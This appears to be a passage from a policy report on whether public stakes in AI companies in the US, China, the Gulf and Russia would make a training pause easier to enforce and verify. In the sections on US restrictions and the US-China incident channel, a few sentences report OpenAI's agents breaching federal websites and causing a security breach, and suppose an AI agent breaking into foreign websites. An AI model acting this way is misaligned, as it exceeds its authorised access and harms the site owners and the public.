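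Barnett recommends measures that would cost relatively little now. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and pay for research on monitoring. They would also require developers to report what their models can do, and protect staff who report problems. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could begin by confidentially exchanging information about their data centres each year and giving advance notice of large training runs. A government that owned its developers could start these exchanges sooner, but one with private developers could get the same information by requiring them to report it.

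State ownership would be most useful in an emergency, if a government had to stop training before it could pass a law. A law passed in advance that let the government order a halt would serve much the same purpose. As an example of continuous inspection, Barnett cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each US commercial nuclear power plant, including the privately owned ones.

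## The United States: proposed public stakes in AI companies

In 2026, US politicians debated whether the public should own part of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 per cent public stake in every large AI company, OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, and President Donald Trump spoke of a partnership with the public but gave no terms. Only Sanders's plan would give the government enough votes to affect training, though just short of what it would need to order a halt. That summer, officials kept new models from two companies off the market, although the government held no stake in either.

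### Sanders's bill

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including those that run data centres, make AI chips, build advanced robots, or develop or sell models that took at least 10^25 operations to train. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, giving the government 50 per cent of every class of share. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis by the centre-right American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government, which would halve everyone else's holding. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate its AI business within 90 days.

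A seven-member commission within the Treasury would vote the shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as the shares allowed. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four members could belong to the same party. The directors would have to promote public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

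Sanders wants the public to be able to restrain AI companies as well as profit from them. He said in his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". He argued in an opinion article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that votes and an equal number of board seats would let the government block harmful decisions.

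The commission could block a decision more easily than it could order a halt. It would hold exactly half the shares, without the extra share that gives the Russian state control of Sber, so it could defeat a proposal by tying the vote but would need at least one other shareholder or director to pass one. If a board had to approve each frontier training run, the commission could refuse, but a run that managers had already started would continue unless a majority voted to stop it. The bill does make the extra vote easier to get, because it also protects other directors from lawsuits when they support the commission's goals.

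A clause on competition is a bigger obstacle to a pause. It bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their behaviour. The commission could vote to stop a training run at OpenAI on safety grounds, but voting to stop all the leading developers at once, as a pause agreement would require, would probably break this rule. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the rule, since the commission's directors would all have the same goals. Congress could add an exception for international agreements, but a Congress willing to legislate for a pause could also order one directly.

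The president also could not simply tell the commission how to vote. This would slow a president who wanted to halt training, but it would also hinder one who wanted to restart it secretly, because at least four commissioners would have to agree. The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but this would reassure a foreign rival only a little. Boards and managers, rather than shareholders, usually decide what to train, and the commission's yearly report on its directors could leave out confidential information.

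The government would learn much more than it does now, because its directors would see each company's plans and budgets. The bill would also require businesses that buy large amounts of AI equipment or services in a year to report their spending and their sellers to the tax authorities. This requirement is meant to catch companies that avoid the tax, but the reports could also help officials find out who had bought large numbers of chips, even if the government held no shares.

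BillTrack50's record of the bill (2026) lists Sanders as the only sponsor and shows no action since it went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Roll Call (2026) judged in June that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control of Congress, but the bill will lapse when the new members take their seats in January 2027, and Trump could veto a new version. Companies or their shareholders might also challenge such a law as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

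### OpenAI's 5 per cent and Trump's partnership

Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly wants every leading American developer to give 5 per cent of its shares to a public fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, citing the Financial Times, describes the talks as conceptual and says a deal might need an act of Congress. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that Altman might also want Trump's friendship or government contracts.

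Reports of the plan do not mention voting rights. Even with them, a 5 per cent shareholder could not win a contested decision or count on a board seat. The plan would therefore give the public some income from AI but give the government almost no control or inside information.

Trump's plans are vaguer. In June he said officials would look into public holdings in AI companies, which might create a "partnership with the American public", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He had voluntary stakes in mind, unlike Sanders's compulsory tax. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a national investment fund for the shares, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put them in Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Bessent's version would probably be the least useful for a pause,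 because it would spread a pause's losses across millions of families and might leave the government with no shareholder votes.

In late September Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers, but when an interviewer asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a government stake in the company. By early December no deal with OpenAI or Anthropic had been announced.

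### The Intel stake and other precedents

The interviewer's example was Intel, the American chip maker. In August 2025 the government agreed to put $8.9 billion into Intel for about a tenth of its shares. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants already promised to Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and the rest came from a programme called Secure Enclave (IBTimes UK 2026, *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*). The government got no seat on the board, so as a shareholder it has little say over what Intel makes and learns little that other investors do not. The stake is a valuable asset, however, and Trump claims it has made the government about $60 billion.

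By December 2026 the administration had stakes in 41 companies, including Intel, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It acquired them without new legislation, by using the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act and by converting government loans into shares, according to the American Action Forum. If an AI developer had no federal loans or grants to convert, the government could get shares only if the developer agreed or Congress required it.

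The most useful precedent for a pause is US Steel, where the government has a golden share that lets it veto some of the company's decisions. None of the 2026 proposals for AI companies includes a similar veto over training runs.

Trump has also considered a stake in the chip designer Nvidia. He said in November that he would have "loved" one but worried about being sued, and CBS News reported in December that he was weighing it again. A stake in Nvidia might make verification harder, though it would not let the government stop a training run. A rival government could use Nvidia's sales records to check an American count of chips, but it would trust those records less if the US government owned part of the company. The US government would also profit from sales that its own export controls restrict. To some extent it already does, since Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government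 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for export licences.

| Plan | Public share | Power to halt training | Inside information | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Can block decisions, but needs an ally to order a halt | Yes, through directors | Still in committee at last report |
| OpenAI's reported plan | 5% | None | Little or none | No deal announced |
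| Trump's partnership | Not stated | None, if it follows the Intel deal | Little, if it follows the Intel deal | Trump "might" do it |
| Intel (precedent) | About 10% | Does not apply | Little | In place since 2025 |

### What a pause would cost the public

In November 2026 OpenAI raised about $11 billion from investors who valued it at $1.25 trillion (Nairametrics 2026, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*). If a pause cut this value by an assumed 25 per cent, the loss would be about $313 billion. The real loss might be larger, because investors are paying mostly for future models, or smaller, because OpenAI would save the cost of training them. For comparison, OpenAI had first hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and concern about AI spending helped bring that down by 11 per cent.

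In this example, the public would lose about $16 billion if it held 5 per cent of OpenAI and about $156 billion if it held 50 per cent. The earlier formula for resistance also counts the private owners' losses, multiplied by the owners' political weight, λ.

| Weight of private losses (λ) | No stake | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $156 billion | $164 billion | $234 billion |
| 1 | $313 billion | $313 billion | $313 billion |
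| 1.5 | $469 billion | $461 billion | $391 billion |

As in the earlier example, a 5 per cent stake barely changes resistance. A 50 per cent stake has a much larger effect, raising resistance by half if λ is 0.5 and lowering it by a sixth if λ is 1.5.

It is hard to say which case better describes the United States. OpenAI has delayed selling shares to the public, so few voters own any directly, and its new investors include a group from the United Arab Emirates. An American president might not care much about OpenAI's investors losing money. But a pause would also hurt companies whose shares millions of Americans hold through their pensions. Eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. λ could therefore be below 1 for OpenAI alone but above 1 for the whole industry.

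Sanders's office estimates that his fund, which would own half of the companies it covers, would be worth $7 trillion. This implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion together, which is far more than the AI developers alone because the total includes chip makers and robot builders. If a pause cut the total by 25 per cent, the public's half would lose $1.75 trillion. If it cut the total by 5 per cent, the loss would be $350 billion.

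The office also claims that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would still shrink, and people might notice. The bill sets the yearly payout at 5 per cent of the fund's average value. If Congress distributed all of it in cash, each of about 340 million Americans would get roughly $1,030. After a year at the lower value, the payment would be about $770. A president who agreed to a pause would have to explain the difference, although payments like this can fall for other reasons. Alaska's fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

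### Conflicts of interest and the argument for votes

The most common warning about public stakes is Kalash's, that a part-owner will be reluctant to investigate its own company. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that the government taxes these companies and buys from them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). In an example from Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), if an AI company grew to be worth $3 trillion, a 2 per cent stake would be worth $60 billion. The government would then have a reason to help the company grow further.

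Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside managers make the investment decisions. A president with such holdings could lose money by agreeing to a pause, even if the government owned no shares.

American Action Forum has almost the opposite worry about Sanders's bill. It expects government directors to put political aims ahead of the business and slow innovation. For someone who wants a pause, that slowdown would be an argument for the bill. The two warnings apply to different kinds of stake. A passive fund would have only the incentive that Axios describes, while a commission with votes and a duty to protect public safety could intervene, as Sanders intends.

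Even so, the commission would face both pressures, because it would also have to consider financial solvency and would manage the fund that paid the public. To keep the companies from influencing the commission, the bill provides that commissioners may not own shares in AI companies, may not have worked for one in the previous two years, and may not join one for five years after leaving the commission. Thailand's experience with tobacco suggests also giving the safety decisions to an agency that does not manage the investment.

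### Restrictions without a shareholding

Senior US officials had discussed taking stakes in AI companies before June 2026, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, but the government did not need a stake in Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market that month. It owned none of the company and used export controls, which it had previously applied to AI hardware but never to a model. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide for most of June, until the government let it restore access around the beginning of July.

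American controls on commercial technology normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends technology abroad or shares it with foreign citizens. A company can comply by withholding its model from customers, without deleting it or stopping training on the next one. A developer that trains a model in an American data centre with American staff exports nothing. The government could perhaps make training harder for a developer that employs many foreign researchers, but that would not amount to a general power to stop training.

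The government dealt with OpenAI less formally. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request, and Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval. The request had no legal force by itself, but Lutnick's department administers the export controls that had just taken Anthropic's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

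Both restrictions concerned release, so they show that the government can quickly limit what private companies sell, but not that it could enforce a pause. Anyone with an account could see whether Fable 5 was available, but inspectors would have to confirm a halt to training. The companies also gave up only a few weeks of sales on models they had already built. They might well go to court over a halt that lasted years, especially if the government's legal authority was as uncertain as it seems to be here.

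Buying shares would not necessarily fill this gap. A stake like the one in Intel would give officials no new power over training, and with half the votes they would still need another board member's support at every company. Passing a law that authorised a halt would take longer than a request from the Commerce Secretary, but probably no longer than passing Sanders's bill, and it would not require the government to take half of a $14 trillion industry.

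### Who wants to slow down

The heads of the two companies are currently more willing than the president to slow down. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both supported pacing the development of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for industry-wide coordination, cooperation between countries, and the outside evaluators mentioned earlier.

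Trump disagrees. Soon after saying the country would not be "putting on brakes", he told TIME (2026), "we're winning against the world by a lot, and I want to keep winning". He also said he did not want to "turn it off", pointing to the money flowing into AI (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Reportedly Wants The Fed To Stop Raising Rates*). But he accepts that companies can go too far. When TIME asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites, he threatened penalties, but added he did not have to destroy the industry.

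These statements are weak evidence that private owners favour a pause and governments oppose it. The companies have asked for a slowdown that would bind their competitors too, and letting in evaluators is the only one of Amodei's three steps that Anthropic has committed to taking alone. OpenAI did make a sacrifice when it paused some of its training after its agents caused a security breach, but in November it was still raising billions of dollars from investors who expect more powerful models. Nobody knows whether either company would accept a long halt once governments were negotiating the details.

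Trump's refusal is equally weak evidence of how an owner would behave, because his government owns no share of either developer and he would presumably want to keep the American lead whether or not it did. A stake might give him one more reason to refuse, since he judges the Intel deal by how much money it has made. A later president who feared AI more could use the same shares to restrain the companies.

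If the White House took voting control of OpenAI and Anthropic today, a pause would probably become less likely, because the decision would pass from executives who say they want to slow down to a president who says he does not. Sanders's bill would partly avoid this by giving the government's votes to commissioners whom the president could not freely choose or dismiss. But a president who opposed a pause could still refuse to sign an agreement with China, and the commission could then slow only American developers while their foreign rivals continued.

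## China, the Gulf and Russia: state-linked developers and how rivals read them

China's most capable AI developers are private companies. Fully state-owned developers in China, the Gulf and Russia are mostly further behind. Beijing could probably halt its private developers without buying them, but it would have more trouble convincing Washington that they had stopped, because American officials seem to doubt China's intentions more than its power over companies.

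### Who owns the developers

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has kept control of the company through two rounds of outside investment. He put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the first, according to stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein*. Most other investors reportedly cannot sell for five years, though the state's AI fund can sell at any time. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang repeatedly told investors he was still committed to artificial general intelligence, so a pause would conflict directly with his plans.

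The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* lists state-backed institutions among the investors in the second round. These institutions may have some influence even without votes, because Liang probably wants state customers and computing power.

DeepSeek publishes little about itself. In July a luggage maker disclosed in a stock-exchange filing that a fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for about 0.83 per cent of the company, implying a value of 351 billion yuan. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* explains that DeepSeek has no routine duty to disclose its finances, but was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai. A listing would produce audited accounts, which a foreign government could compare with China's count of DeepSeek's chips.

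Alibaba, which trains the Qwen models, already publishes such accounts because its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. The state owns almost none of the company. In 2023 a body linked to China's internet regulator took a 1 per cent "golden share" in an Alibaba subsidiary, apparently to supervise online content. The share is not known to cover model training.

China Telecom, one of DeepSeek's new investors, is state-owned and trains its own TeleChat models. It trained the 2024 version entirely on Chinese-made chips, so no American chip seller would have a record of the chips. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a government-backed institute, built its 2025 model Intern-S1 by further training an Alibaba model. This took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, about seven times what the draft treaty would allow for further training of an existing model.

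| Developer | Who controls it | Published model | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder | V3, 2024 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba | Private shareholders and managers | Qwen2.5-72B, 2024 | 8 × 10^24 |
| China Telecom | Chinese state | TeleChat2-115B, 2024 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi government | Falcon 180B, 2023 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Humain | Saudi sovereign wealth fund | ALLaM 34B, 2025 | Unknown |
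| Sber | Russian state | GigaChat 3 Ultra, 2025 | Probably above 10^24 |

These estimates assume six operations per parameter for each token. The first four models would have broken the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, but a pause starting at 10^26 would have affected none of them. Developers have since trained larger models, so the leading Chinese companies may be close to the higher limit or past it. A high threshold would mainly bind private companies in the United States and China, while a low one would also bind state-owned developers in several countries.

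The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to its ability. DeepSeek-V3 took slightly fewer than Falcon 180B, which came out 15 months earlier, but was far more capable. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chip makers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*.

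### How Beijing directs private developers

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, argues that Beijing has little need to buy its AI companies because it can already steer them. Companies must register their models, and officials can review their security, restrict their data or give them informal instructions. State-owned companies are also important customers and partners, and the government can decide who gets to use state computing centres.

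China's current five-year plan includes national monitoring and dispatch of computing power. The essay presents this mainly as industrial policy, but it could also help with a pause, because a government that tracks computing power and decides where it goes already has part of the chip register that the draft treaty requires.

The essay also explains why Beijing avoids taking companies over. Leading developers depend on young engineers who might leave, and on the freedom to experiment. A nationalised company could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. This disadvantage would matter less during a pause, when slower research is part of the aim, but would matter again afterwards.

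Beijing has restricted AI work several times without owning the companies. Since August 2023, companies have had to satisfy regulators before offering chatbots to the public. In June 2025, several leading chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs during the national university entrance exams, to prevent cheating. That September, the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies, including Alibaba, to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

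Of these measures, the chip order is the closest to a pause, because it restricted something developers need for training. It may also have had lasting effects. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, while China tried to build its own. But none of these measures stopped a training run, and The Cairo Review gives no example of one that did.

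Beijing could probably stop a Chinese developer from training. According to the essay, in a crisis Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing, control of computing power and direct instructions, and would take ownership only if these failed. A developer that needs official goodwill for its licences and customers would be unwise to refuse. Full ownership would therefore add little to Beijing's power to halt training at home.

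Beijing has less power over Chinese companies when they rent computing capacity in foreign data centres. Washington may have more influence over those centres, and in November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips there. Beijing may also know less about its developers than outsiders assume. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

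### How each side interprets the other's role

The Cairo Review essay warns that each government may mistake the other's growing involvement in AI for militarisation. Its main example is the early 2026 dispute in which the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has also placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications. According to the essay, Chinese analysts take all this as proof that the US government will not let a company's principles limit military use, while American analysts often treat Chinese developers as already effectively nationalised.

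If this is right, a US government that bought AI developers to prepare for a pause could alarm Beijing. But the essay neither names nor quotes these analysts. It also predicts that Beijing will see the American restrictions on Fable 5 as further evidence that US developers belong to a national-security system. This is an inference, and the essay cites no Chinese statement to support it.

Public statements support part of the argument. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, has accused Washington of militarising AI, pointing to drones, missiles and everyday software, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. However, both men were talking about what the other country's AI does, and neither mentioned who owned the developers.

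American suspicion of DeepSeek also began before the state bought any of it. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. DeepSeek was still privately owned at the time. It relied on money from Liang's hedge fund and took no outside investment until a year later. The Cairo Review disputes the official's claim and sees no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the military industry.

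Chinese commentators have also explained American behaviour without referring to ownership. Before the September summit, state media and other commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). The evidence shows mutual suspicion about military use and motives. More state ownership could plausibly worsen that suspicion, but the evidence does not show that it would.

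### Whether visible control makes a promise more believable

A rival might trust a pause promise more when the government making it clearly controls its AI developers, but the gain is small if the rival mainly doubts the government's willingness to stop them. The rival has to believe both that the government can stop them and that it wants to. Suppose, with invented figures, that Washington is 95 per cent sure that Beijing could stop its developers but only 40 per cent sure that it would choose to. Washington's confidence that Beijing will stop them is then 38 per cent. If Beijing bought every AI company in China, that could rise to 40 per cent at most, because the purchase would address only the doubt about Beijing's ability.

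Ownership could make more difference in the United States. Suppose Beijing is 60 per cent sure that Washington could stop American developers and 40 per cent sure that it would want to. Its overall confidence that Washington would stop them is then 24 per cent. If public ownership raised the first figure to 95 per cent, overall confidence would rise to 38 per cent. But if Beijing took public ownership as a sign of militarisation and the second figure fell below about 25 per cent, its overall confidence would be lower than before.

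Bessent's words suggest that China's intentions are the main problem, at least for Washington. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said, according to NDTV Profit. He did not claim that Beijing lacked the power to stop its companies. He was also defending American policy, so he may have overstated his certainty. There is less direct evidence on whether Chinese officials doubt Washington's power over its developers, but the summer's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI may have reassured them that it has some.

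### The US–China dialogue

In May 2026, after Donald Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the Chinese and US governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York and left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The talks took place during wider trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive.

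The Washington summit later that week turned these talks into a formal dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promise discussions of AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The announcements use different names for the dialogue because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but China kept "AI". Neither announcement mentions a limit on training, or who owns or controls the developers.

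The incident channel, however, depends on government control of developers. Triolo thinks one likely use would be to report an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government can report such an incident only if the developer tells it what happened. It would probably hear sooner from a developer it owned, but might be slower to tell a rival because it would be admitting its own mistake.

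On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue.

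Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi both wanted safety rules and would work together on reasonable ones, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. But VOA reports that he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent's account of the meeting covers human control of military decisions but does not mention who owns AI developers. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

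### The Gulf: revenue, prestige and American chips

The Gulf governments have no part in this dialogue, but they own AI developers at home and shares in some of the leading American ones. Kalash notes that they are building AI with money from sovereign wealth funds. Their holdings make them a useful test of the claim that owners resist a pause to protect their revenue and prestige.

Besides the Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi has G42, a company that trains some models but matters more for its data centres. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, and its shareholders include Microsoft and the state investor Mubadala. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain in 2025, with the crown prince as its chairman.

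Much of the Gulf's investment in frontier AI is in American companies. MGX, a fund that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026, shortly before SpaceX bought the company. If a pause cut the value of that investment by 25 per cent, Humain would lose $750 million, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the Public Investment Fund's more than $900 billion in assets. The Gulf funds are small shareholders, so they could not order a pause themselves.

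Data centres probably matter more. G42 is building a very large site in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as a customer, and a pause could reduce demand for training and leave some of it unused. The site could still run existing models, so it is uncertain how much income a pause would cost.

The sites could also soon host frontier training runs, even if the Gulf's own developers were not ready for them. In November 2025, Washington allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. If each chip is two and a half times as fast as a good chip from 2023 and runs at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, 35,000 of them would complete 10^26 operations in about 33 days. A pause between the United States and China would therefore need to cover the Gulf, or developers from either country could rent chips there.

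Prestige is harder to measure. The United Arab Emirates wants to be a world leader in AI by 2031, and Saudi Arabia set out in its 2020 strategy to rank among the top 15 countries by 2030 and attract about $20 billion of investment. Both governments could pursue these goals by using AI widely and running data centres, without training the world's most capable models. A pause that stopped only the leading developers might help theirs catch up.

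Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognises that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but sets no limit on training. Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, has warned against overregulating it, comparing this to the Middle East's long ban on the printing press. That suggests he would be reluctant to support a pause, but he was not responding to a particular proposal.

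The Gulf states may have little choice about joining a pause, because they need American licences to buy advanced chips. Washington attached security and reporting conditions to the 2025 sales, and G42 had already removed Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested in 2024. The United States may therefore find it easier to restrict training by the Gulf's state-linked companies than by its own private developers. This might not reassure China, which could suspect Washington of letting American companies continue their work in Abu Dhabi, much as the Soviet Union complained about French tests during the nuclear testing moratorium.

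### Russia

Sber is a clearer example of state ownership, but Russia is further from the frontier. Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra has about 700 billion parameters and uses about 36 billion of them for each token. Training a model like this passes 10^24 operations after 4.6 trillion tokens, and developers usually train models of this size on more. The draft treaty's limit would probably bind Sber. A limit of 10^26 probably would not for now, because Western sanctions make it hard for Russia to buy enough chips.

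Sber has little revenue to lose in a pause, since nearly all its profit comes from banking. It paid 787 billion roubles in dividends for 2024, about half to the state, and stopping work on new GigaChat models would hardly change the payout. Prestige may matter more to the government. Vladimir Putin has claimed that Russian AI developers can compete internationally, according to aif.ru's *Трамп и Си условились, что ИИ нельзя пускать на самотек*.

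A rival would have good reason to want proof that Sber had stopped, since Moscow hid its whaling and biological weapons. Sber's published accounts would help only a little, because a bank buys computers for many purposes. Under sanctions, Russian buyers often get foreign chips through intermediaries in other countries, so Nvidia's sales figures would not show how many chips Russia has.
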